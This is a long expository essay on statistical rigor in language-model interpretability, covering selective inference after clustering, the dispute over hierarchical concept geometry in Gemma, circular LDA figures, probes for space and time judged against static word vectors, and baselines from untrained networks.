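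The method depends on knowing σ². If the researcher uses ε = 0.5 but assumes half the true variance, the two parts have a correlation of 1/3. Splitting 100 points of pure noise into two groups at the average of their first parts would then typically leave a separation of about 0.55 between the groups' second parts, with a p-value of about 0.007. With activations, the researcher would need to know the whole covariance matrix. Chen and Gao cite a proof that no one can split a single normal vector into independent parts without knowing its covariance.

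*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduces count splitting, the version for counts. The method was developed for counts of the RNA molecules detected from each gene in each cell. The paper's opening example simulates 500 identical cells with five genes and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. An ordinary test then gives small p-values for all five genes. Count splitting randomly assigns each counted molecule to one of two tables, so the researcher can cluster the cells with one and test the genes with the other. The tables are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Activations are not counts, so count splitting can't be used on them directly.

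They also considered clustering with some genes and testing the others. This is valid if the genes vary independently, but it can't test every gene against the same clusters. It would usually fail for activations because their entries are correlated. Clusters formed from chance variation in one half of the entries would tend to differ in the other half too.

The review by Neufeld, Perry and Witten compares these methods on real cells. For 1,000 cells of one type, where few differences should exist, thinning gave p-values that were still somewhat too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. Conditioning did better, but it did worse when they built this test set slightly differently. On a mixture of two cell types, 800 of 1,000 genes had p < 0.01 with the ordinary test, compared with between 644 and 714 with the corrected methods. Thinning also adds random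 noise before clustering, so two researchers with the same data can find different clusters and test different hypotheses.

### Clustering when nobody knows the covariance

The test by Gao and colleagues also needs the covariance to be known or well estimated. Using data with one true group and data with two, Chen and Gao show that both obvious estimates cause problems after clustering. The covariance within the found clusters is too small, because k-means forms compact clusters. An existing test for k-means that used this estimate gave false positives 16% of the time at the 5% level. The covariance of the whole sample is too large if the groups really differ, because it includes the distance between them. With that estimate, the test detected only 18% of real differences, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance.

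Their own test avoids estimating the covariance. It randomly rotates the points in the two clusters, preserving their overall average and covariance, and leaves all other points in place. If all the points in the two clusters share one mean, every such arrangement is equally likely, whatever the true covariance. The program reruns the clustering after each rotation and keeps only arrangements that produce the same two clusters. The p-value is based on how the real T² ranks among the T² values from the kept arrangements. In the same example, this test had 5.7% false positives and detected 99% of real differences.

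In a larger set of simulations, the ordinary T² test rejected between 85% and 100% of true null hypotheses. The new test controlled its error rate for all four kinds of covariance that Chen and Gao tried. With k-means and 100 or 200 points, its power was above 98% in every setting, though they counted only runs in which k-means had recovered two true groups. Data thinning with the sample covariance was valid but too conservative, with about 2% false positives at the 5% level.

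One of their applications is close to an activation plot. They used a pretrained language model to convert each of a set of patients' drug reviews into a vector of 384 numbers, then reduced the vectors to 20 principal components computed from other reviews. For 300 reviews of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, k-means found three clusters that closely matched these conditions, and the test rejected equality for every pair of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less.

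They then used k-means to divide 75 low-rated reviews of birth control into two clusters. The ordinary test gave p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the new one gave p = 0.14. A researcher relying on the ordinary test could have read a few reviews from each cluster, named the difference, and published it. The new test's result shows that the clusters are weak evidence of a difference, though it doesn't prove that the reviews were all alike.

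### Clusters in a network's latent space

A related problem is finding which original measurements differ between two clusters. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, simulated groups that differed in only two of ten correlated features. After k-means, ordinary tests also found differences in features where the groups had the same mean. Their correction uses a truncated normal distribution, as in the layer example, but its limits are the values at which the clustering would change.

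*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to data that pass through a neural network before clustering. An encoder network compresses each input into a shorter vector, and k-means clusters those vectors. The encoder uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so as the program varies the tested difference, the encoder is linear until some unit switches on or off. The program checks these linear pieces one at a time and collects every range of values of the difference that gives the same final clusters.

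In 10,000 simulations without any real clusters for each combination of sample size and dimension, their test kept the false positive rate below 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded 5% for every combination. They also applied both tests to immune cells of a single type, divided into three clusters. Depending on the pair of clusters, the ordinary test found differences in 426 to 717 of 1,000 genes, and their test found differences in 34 to 99. With three cell types, their test found differences in 279 to 699. Nobody knows which genes truly differ, so these counts don't measure the test's accuracy.

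The theory requires that the encoder's training data be independent of the data under test. A finished language model would usually meet this condition, unless someone had fine-tuned it on the same prompts. But the method can't be applied to most language models as it stands. It tests differences in normally distributed numerical inputs, whereas a language model's inputs are tokens. It also requires the network to be piecewise linear, and a transformer's attention layers are not. A researcher would do better to treat the activations as the data, reduce them to a few components, and then use the 2026 test by Chen and Gao.

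### Obstacles with real activations

These tests assume normal data. Chen and Gao found that their test tolerated moderately heavy tails after k-means, and that cutting off 5% of the entries at zero raised the false positive rate to at most 7.1%. After hierarchical clustering, heavy tails pushed the error rate above its nominal level. Real activations may depart further from normality. If they form a single curved or lopsided cloud, the test could reject a common mean without there being separate groups. Rejection would be correct if the means varied gradually from prompt to prompt, as they might with sentiment, but a small p-value still wouldn't establish that the activations fall into distinct types.

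Dependence between prompts is probably a more common problem. All of these tests, including Hotelling's, treat the rows of data as independent, so the researcher should first average the token positions within each prompt. If the prompts share templates, the averaged rows may still be dependent. Chen and Gao leave correlated observations to future work.

The researcher also has to describe the choice precisely enough for a program to repeat it. A program can repeat "We ran k-means with three clusters at layer 14", but not "We looked through the layers and this one seemed interesting", because nobody can say which other data sets would have seemed interesting in the same way. The choice of which clusters to test can also be a problem. Chen and Gao's test is valid if the researcher fixes the pair of clusters in advance or tests every pair, but if the researcher picks the two that look furthest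 apart, the calculation would have to include that choice too.

Conditioning can also discard most of the evidence, especially when a program holds extra details fixed to speed up the calculation. On 72 leukemia samples, Chen and Gao's full test gave p-values of 0.005 and 0.015 for two pairs of clusters dominated by different types of leukemia. A faster version, which allows only one number to vary, gave 0.97 and 0.21 for the same pairs. The full test took only two to five seconds with 200 points, so there is little reason to use the faster version here.

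### When to collect new prompts instead

If the labels were fixed in advance, testing on new prompts is usually better. Such a test accounts for every choice the researcher made, including informal ones, without assuming normality, and it also measures how large the separation is. Hotelling's test is still useful as a quick check on the existing prompts.

New prompts can test whether clusters found in the activations separate only if the researcher can label the prompts without looking at their activations. One way is to read the original prompts in each cluster and write down a rule that seems to distinguish them, for example that one cluster contains medical questions and the other legal ones. Someone then labels new prompts by that rule, from the text alone, and the researcher checks whether their activations separate. This also tests the interpretation of the clusters, which is usually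 what the researcher wants to claim. If no one can state a rule, the researcher can assign new prompts to clusters by their activations and test for a difference in something else, such as how often human readers judge the model's answers to be false.

Selective inference is most useful when more data is unavailable. A researcher may have only 60 recorded cases of a rare failure, or saved activations from a model that its developer has withdrawn. If a fixed procedure chose the clusters, a conditional test lets the researcher use all 60 cases both to find the clusters and to test them.

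## What happened when published language-model geometry was tested?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model represents hierarchical relations, such as dogs being mammals and mammals being animals. Critics then ran their code on nonsense concepts and got much the same geometry.

### How the concept vectors were made

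Park and colleagues studied Gemma-2B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They used its unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score tokens, which have 2,048 entries each. They treated a concept as a set of tokens, so "mammal" includes " dog", " cats" and " Tiger". One concept falls under another if the second contains all of the first's tokens. They took 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

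The first step is whitening. If γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, the whitened vector is

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ),

which gives the vocabulary a variance of one in every direction. Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, to be perpendicular, and whitening is their estimate of the transformation that achieves this. It doesn't change the model's predictions as long as the activations undergo the opposite transformation.

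The second step fits a vector to each concept. Let m be the average of the concept's whitened tokens and C their covariance. The direction u is C⁻¹m scaled to length one, and the concept vector is ℓ = (u·m)u. This is much like LDA with a single class contrasted with the center of the vocabulary. Most concepts have far fewer than 2,048 tokens, so C has no inverse, and Park and colleagues replace it with a shrinkage estimate that works like a ridge penalty.

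Their theory says that adding the "animal" vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds. From this they derive that the parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

It is also perpendicular to the difference between two children's vectors, such as ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. Under certain conditions, the vectors for a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four.

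The first version of the paper supported these claims with scatterplots of tokens, a heatmap of cosine similarities, and one held-out test. In that test, Park and colleagues fitted each concept vector on 80% of the concept's tokens and found that the other 20% projected onto it about where the theory predicted. They did not repeat any of these analyses with shuffled tokens or made-up concepts.

### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

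In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the published code with its original settings on concepts that they thought should not show the published geometry. One set was emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. Because joy and sadness are opposites, they expected joy words to have negative coordinates on the sadness axis, but the words clustered around zero. Another set had five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. These nonsense categories also formed simplices, and their plots showed the same right angles as the animal plots. When the researchers replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random numbers, the animal categories still formed the same shapes.

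Chance alone should produce clear clusters in the nonsense plots. Because whitening equalizes the variance, the averages of two random 100-word categories should be about √(2 × 2,048/100), or 6.4, within-class standard deviations apart when measured on the same words used to compute them.

They concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They illustrate the argument with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, and we can give each a length of one. Now invent some categories. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each concept vector is the average of its tokens, then

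- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- blegg · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

All the predicted right angles appear, although the categories are made up and nothing depends on what the model learned. (The example as Golechha and colleagues posted it adds the token vectors instead of averaging them. The first product is then −2, but averaging fits the scale that Park and colleagues use. Subtracting the overall average first, as whitening does, tilts the six vectors slightly away from one another and leaves all three products at zero.)

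Gemma's 256,000 token vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues reply that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of 1/√2,048, or 0.02, so the relations should still hold approximately. If the token vectors have similar lengths, whitening guarantees a typical value of about this size over all pairs of tokens, whatever the model learned. But pairs within one category make up a tiny fraction of the roughly 33 billion pairs, so the tokens in a category could be strongly similar to one another without noticeably changing the average.

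The argument from high dimension is also incomplete. If parent and child vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference, child minus parent, would be −0.71, far from the zero that the hierarchical relation requires. That relation holds only if the child vector contains the whole parent vector as a component. In the six-token example, it does because token a helps define both "lant" and "blegg".

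### Park's reply

Park answered that the emotion plot did not test the theory, because Golechha and colleagues had plotted joy words without fitting a joy vector. With both vectors fitted, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference vector (sadness minus joy) was 0.68. Joy and sadness are siblings, so the theory predicts that they share an "emotion" component, which fits a positive cosine. It doesn't predict a right angle between them. The critics still have a practical point, since a joy vector that doesn't point away from sadness could be awkward to use for steering.

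Park agreed that the first version lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept. Another shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens, so that "mammal" becomes an arbitrary set of vectors but is still a subset of "animal". Park and colleagues fitted the concept vectors once on all the tokens and once on a random 70% of them, drawn separately for each concept. The table shows the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector.

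| Comparison | Fitted on all tokens | Fitted on separate 70% draws |
|---|---|---|
| Real hierarchy | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings | close to 0 | about −0.2 |
| Real vectors, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |

The shuffled result in the first column supports the critics, because with all the tokens included, a meaningless hierarchy is as orthogonal as a real one. An appendix to the revised paper explains why, using plain averages, which are similar to the fitted vectors. Suppose a parent has N tokens, n of which make up the child, and the token vectors are perpendicular with squared length d. The dot product of the child and parent averages is nd/(nN), or d/N. The squared length of the parent average is also d/N, so the shared tokens are enough to make the difference between the two averages perpendicular to the parent average.

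In the second column, only the shuffled hierarchies lost the right angle, and Park and colleagues take this as evidence that real hierarchies are orthogonal for a different reason. The −0.2 follows from the same algebra. For a parent with 100 tokens and a child with 40, the 70% draws contain 70 and 28 tokens, of which about 20 are shared. The dot product of the two averages is still about d/100, but the parent's squared length rises to d/70 because an average of fewer tokens is noisier. The cosine is then −0.21.

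The shuffled concepts lose their right angle because their vectors are entirely noise, which differs between draws. Real concepts keep theirs because their tokens share a property that dominates the average whichever 70% are drawn. This is a finding about Gemma that random unembeddings would not reproduce. It doesn't show that the shared property is semantic hierarchy, because any nested grouping with a stable average would behave similarly.

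Even the right angle between a parent vector and its children's differences from it is then partly a result of arithmetic. If the children cover all the parent's tokens without overlapping, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs. The children's weighted differences from the parent therefore cancel, and the weighted average of their dot products with the parent vector is exactly zero. A near-zero dot product for one child still means that this child lies about as far along the parent direction as its siblings do on average.

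The 70% draws also still overlap, so part of the original artifact remains. Fitting parent and child on disjoint tokens would make the test sharper. In the example above, noise would give a cosine of −0.53 if half of each concept's tokens were used for each vector.

The second weakness is that the shuffled baseline doesn't account for related words. The paper's sample tokens include plural and capitalized forms, and if "cat" and "cats" are both in the vocabulary, a random draw can put one in the parent's sample and the other in the child's. Their vectors are probably similar because they are forms of one word. Shuffling tokens individually separates these forms. A better control would keep all forms of a word together and shuffle whole words among the categories.

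### What is left of each claim

The best evidence in the revised paper is for the existence of concept vectors, which the critics disputed least. Park and colleagues fitted each vector on 70% of a concept's tokens and projected the rest onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out members also scored about 0. Families of related words may account for some of the score, but the tokens of most concepts clearly share a direction.

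The shuffled control also supports a weaker claim about hierarchy. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird have noticeably similar vectors in Gemma, and the similarity disappears when the unembeddings are shuffled. Sibling concepts mostly contain different tokens, so shared tokens can't explain the similarity.

In an intervention test, adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the scores of animal tokens relative to plant tokens by an average of 5.1, while mammals and reptiles shifted relative to each other by an average of −0.06 (standard deviation 1.2). This result adds less evidence than it seems to, because a token's score is the product of its unembedding and the activation, so the change is the same for every prompt and follows directly from the projections. The averages also cover all token pairs, probably including tokens used to fit the direction.

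The critics showed that the original evidence for orthogonality could not distinguish a real hierarchy from a made-up one. Park and colleagues showed that the real vectors contain more than noise, and they found the same pattern in LLaMA-3-8B. Neither side showed that the pattern is specific to meaning. The pattern also depends on whitening, because the cosines were no longer close to zero when Park and colleagues only centered the unembeddings. They regard whitening as the correct way to measure angles, so this result is consistent with their theory, but the right angles are not a property of the unembeddings as the model stores them.

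Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the test on Gemma 2B with separate 70% draws. True parents again gave cosines close to zero, and shuffled parents did not. The comparison with shuffled parents is weak, since two unrelated vectors would fail the test anyway. Their more important result comes from artificial vectors built from a formula in which words appear together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. They used no language model to build these vectors, yet the cosines were also close to zero, though not exactly zero.

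Nava and Wyart infer that the geometry needs no mechanism specific to hierarchy. Their formula takes its distances from WordNet, so the hierarchy is already in the input. The right angles may therefore reflect how people use words, while giving little support to the theory that a model arranges its concepts this way so that it can adjust them separately. All these tests cover a narrow range of concepts. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, the method works only for concepts expressed as single tokens, so it can't test whether the model places Babe Ruth under "baseball player". That 2026 paper instead maps a child concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one.

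The claim about simplices held up less well. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Similarly, up to 2,049 points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex unless they happen to line up in a comparable way. A handful of categories was almost certain to form one, so Golechha and colleagues are right that the shape is uninformative. The revised paper moved the simplex result to an appendix. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) still presented polytopes as a main result in their conference slides. However, the slides define the polytope as the convex hull of the concept vectors (the smallest convex shape containing them), and every set of vectors has one.

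Park argued in defense that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length as well as a direction, and that the theory predicts that tokens will gather at the corners. This is testable, unlike the shape. A whitened token typically has a length of about 45. The average of 100 random tokens has a length of about 4.5, but for tokens with an average cosine similarity of only 0.1, it is about 15. A reader of the critique drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and found that their simplices were smaller than those for animals. But the paper's scatterplots show the tokens used to fit the vectors, so they exaggerate how tightly the tokens gather. Plotting the held-out 30% would show by how much.

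### Word relations that tighten after LDA

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms formed by related pairs of words. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should equal the step from Switzerland to Bern, so that the four words form a parallelogram. They first searched the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They found mostly noise, so they turned to the activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-2b.

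Li and colleagues took word pairs from an existing dataset of relations and subtracted one activation from the other in each pair. The differences did not cluster well by relation. The first principal component mainly reflected word length, which spoils the example above because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. To remove such directions, which they call distractors, they applied LDA with the relations as classes. In the resulting figure, the clusters are much tighter and the four place names nearly form a parallelogram.

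As far as the paper indicates, this figure is a labeled projection fitted to the same points it shows. Li and colleagues include no version with held-out word pairs or shuffled relations. The parallelogram is especially easy to overinterpret. It is exact when the Austria–Vienna difference vector equals the Switzerland–Bern one. Both vectors belong to the same class, and LDA favors axes along which vectors in the same class differ little. With few enough word pairs, LDA could turn any two pairs that share a label into a perfect parallelogram, even if the pairs are unrelated.

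The paper doesn't give the number of word pairs in the figure, so the contribution of noise can only be bounded. Each activation vector has 2,304 entries. The table applies the LDA formula for meaningless labels to two relations of equal size.

| Word pairs in total | False separation, all 2,304 dimensions | False separation, 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | no upper limit | 2.0 |
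| 1,000 | no upper limit | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

In the first two rows, complete data piling is possible, and how far the clusters tighten depends on how the software handles the missing inverse. Splitting the same number of pairs among more relations makes the averages noisier, and pairs that share a word aren't independent, which reduces the effective sample further. Noise could account for all the tightening with a few hundred pairs and no prior dimension reduction, but it would account for very little with tens of thousands of pairs.

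An appendix reports how well the clusters separate at different layers, using the silhouette score. The score compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and equals 1 when every cluster collapses to a single point. Li and colleagues conclude that the relations are easier to separate in the middle layers. If the scores were computed on the same points used to fit LDA, they have the same problem as the figure. The comparison between layers is more trustworthy than any single score, because the false separation from LDA depends on n and d, which are the same at every layer.

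The relations may well be real. Marinov and colleagues plotted differences between translated words on directions fitted without them, and most languages still stood out. But Li and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the clusters were already there and distractors hid them. A researcher could test this by removing only the word-length direction, which doesn't require the relation labels. If the clusters then tighten about as much as they do after LDA, distractors were hiding them. If they hardly change, either LDA removed other distractors, as Li and colleagues suspect, or it fitted the labels. To distinguish these, a researcher could fit LDA on 80% of the pairs in each relation and plot the remaining 20%, keeping pairs that share a word on the same side of the split. The project code is public, so this should take little work.

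### The feature lobes in the same paper

In the same paper, Li and colleagues were much more careful when they tested whether features that tend to be active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran a layer 12 autoencoder with about 16,000 features on 50,000 documents and recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the features using only this record. One group, or "lobe", was active mostly on code and mathematics, and the others mostly on English text.

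In a t-SNE plot of the feature directions, colored by lobe, each lobe occupies its own region. The colors come from when features are active and the positions from the directions in which they point, so this plot isn't circular in the way the LDA figure is. Instead of relying on the plot, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They then repeated the training with random directions in place of the real ones. Accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with the random ones.

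A second test grouped the features by direction and measured how much those groups agreed with the lobes. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average after shuffling the direction-based groups. The researchers tried five ways of scoring how often features are active together and reported these results for the one that worked best. That choice can't explain the agreement, since the best of five chance results would typically be about one standard deviation above average.

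Numbers this large rule out random geometry, but they don't measure how distinct the lobes are, because with thousands of features even a weak pattern would be many standard deviations from chance. The held-out accuracy is a better guide to how distinct they are. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Features with similar directions often respond to similar activations, so direction and activity should agree somewhat in any autoencoder, perhaps even one trained on a network with random weights. Running the tests on such a network would show how much of the agreement comes from what Gemma learned.

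### How common are such figures?

These two papers can't show how often interpretability researchers publish circular figures. Critics singled out the first, and the second is useful here because it contains both kinds of analysis. Estimating the frequency would require a survey like the one Kriegeskorte and colleagues did for brain imaging. For each labeled plot, it would need to record whether the labels were used to fit the axes, whether the plotted points were also used, and whether the paper shows held-out points or a refit with shuffled labels.

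Judging how much the answer matters would also require n and d. The LDA figure in *The Geometry of Concepts* would be hard to classify on that point.

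## If the separation holds on new examples, has the network learned the concept?

If honest and dishonest answers still separate on 200 prompts that had no influence on the axis, the difference is real and would very likely appear on more prompts of the same kind. But a researcher might get the same plot without a neural network, by counting how often each answer contains words such as "honestly" or "never" and fitting an axis to the counts. New prompts would share any such difference in wording.

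To show that the network learned the concept, a researcher has to compare the network with something that clearly didn't learn it. Showing that the network uses the concept requires changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. They used the same method to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and applied it to four other datasets. On names left out of the regression's training data, predictions from the largest model's activations explained 91% of the variance in coordinates and 84% in death years.

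The best-known figure in Gurnee and Tegmark's "Language Models Represent Space and Time" is a recognizable map of the world. Every point on it comes from the test set, so the map is not an artifact of double dipping. When splitting the data, they also kept together works by the same artist and New York buildings in the same complex.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports that a linear probe can recover a map of places from a language model's activations, and presents this as evidence that such models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". It also explains how a probe could produce such a map from a network that doesn't contain one. Suppose the network represents only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A probe for latitude can then give France's direction a weight of 46 and Kenya's a weight of 0. With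 weights like these for both latitude and longitude, every place will land near the middle of its country, but the map's geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the training data. The model's predictions put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since yes-or-no features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

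### The same map from word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of this is possible with static word vectors. A static vector summarizes which words tend to appear near a given word in a large body of text. Each word has one vector, so "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Texas. For each of three published sets of vectors, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and repeated the regression with the same training and test names as the original.

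The word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on death years, although no network had processed the names. Nearby places share languages, climates and institutions, so people use overlapping words to write about them. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to American universities, and southern ones to words such as "dengue". Together, these words roughly locate a place, although none of them is a coordinate.

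Part of the remaining gap comes from names that are ambiguous or misleading when read word by word. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are just as static as word vectors but each belong to a particular place or person. The table compares them on the names that have an article vector. Cells with two numbers show latitude and longitude.

| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error, km | R², death year | Median error, years |
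|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2's on death years. On places, however, Pythia's typical error is half that of the article vectors. Large errors dominate R², so Pythia must make some very bad predictions that offset many good ones. The article vectors have two advantages, because the researcher has already identified the right article and the place names in the dataset come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors only as proof that fixed associations can contain this much geography.

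### What the language models add

Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Using the average location of each place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, every method orders places poorly. Richer word associations would also improve this coarse sorting, so Llama-2 could have this advantage without an internal map.

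I think this slightly understates what the models represent. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a list of countries could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation within countries rose from about 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2 therefore holds more information about location within countries than the original probe revealed. The original probe probably missed some of it because a probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right. Sorting the historical figures by century is also most of the task, because their death years span nearly 2,800 years and the century alone predicts them with an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

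Leaving out larger blocks is a harder test. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every representation predicted the missing places' locations worse than guessing their average location would have. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. But a network with a usable map could also fail this test. Without the Americas, the probe trains on few western longitudes and has to extrapolate, and it may have learned to rely on country features that don't help locate places on the missing continent. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Llama-2 has no map, though success would have been strong evidence that it has one.

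Barenholtz tested predictions of death years by leaving out each of five long periods in turn. R² was slightly above zero for Llama-2 (0.19) and Pythia (0.11) but negative for all the static vectors (−0.11 to −0.27). Gurnee and Tegmark had found that leaving out a single century made almost no difference, but a probe trained on the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries can place the sixteenth between them from shared vocabulary. The language models' small success on longer periods is harder to explain that way.

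The largest network in these comparisons is Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and current models may do much better on the held-out continents. Barenholtz recommends reporting results from static vectors alongside any claim that a network represents a property, and saying whether the network sorts in the same way but more finely or does something different in kind. A researcher could test this with prompts whose words point to the wrong answer, such as a passage about Paris, Texas, that never names the state.

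### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz ran the same comparison on two papers about states that sound more internal. For *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg wrote 200 short sentences, half describing physical, social or other pain and half describing things that resemble it, such as fear or a harmless bodily sensation. In each of 25 open models, they removed the principal components that dominated the control sentences, then fitted a class-mean direction. On the more naturally worded version of the dataset, the AUC was 0.93 to 1.00 for the fitted sentences and 0.91 to 1.00 for held-out ones, so fitting had inflated the separation very little.

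In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

Averaged word vectors separated pain from the control sentences with a held-out AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, on stories that another model wrote under the same instructions because the originals are not public. Even the vector for the emotion's name, with no stories, gave 0.75 to 0.80. A story that can't use the word "grief" can still mention funerals, empty chairs and old photographs, and those words often appear near "grief" in other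 text.

The language models did better than the word vectors on several tests. Their pain directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in all 25 models, while the word vectors reached an AUC of only about 0.7. In the third version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues responded by building pain directions from four sets of static vectors, confirming that these directions separate the sentences, and testing whether they share other properties of the models' directions. The projections in the table are in standard deviations.

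| Property | 25 language models | Static word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out AUC, pain against controls | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity between directions from two versions of the dataset | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Projection of first-person pain sentences | 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Projection of third-person pain sentences | −0.07 | 0.29 to 1.15 |
| Conversations hostile to the model, minus conversations with a suffering user | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |

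The models' directions depend on who is in pain, and averaged word vectors mostly don't capture this. That is good evidence that the network adds something to the words, but it is less certain what it adds. The hostile conversations contain insults and threats, while those with a suffering user contain grief and illness, so the two groups differ in content as well as in target. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, activations along the direction rose only about half as far above their level in neutral conversations. The target matters, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The activations also come from the point where the model is about to reply, so they can't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever speaks next.

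One control in the emotion paper suits this problem because it holds the words almost constant. Sofroniew and colleagues used a sentence about taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion directions responded to the change, which is hard to explain if they only track a list of associated words.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

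Static word vectors don't use a network, but they are still trained on billions of words. A network with random weights is a different kind of comparison because it has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found voxels whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders, and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

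The paper's experiments show how this happens with probes. In one, the researchers averaged the activations of the language model BERT over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They repeated this with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random copies. Random layers still preserve information about which words a sentence contains, so a review containing "terrible" gives a different activation from one containing "wonderful", and the probe learns to tell them apart.

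Another experiment used the places from Gurnee and Tegmark and the small model Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained token vectors that enter the first layer and randomized only the layers above. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, but as with the feature lobes, this doesn't make the gain large, because the random copies hardly differ from one another.

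Comparisons with untrained networks need care because a trained network that fails to beat them may still represent the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, where only BERT's middle layers beat randomly initialized copies. Much of the information is already in the token vectors and survives random layers, so training has little to add.

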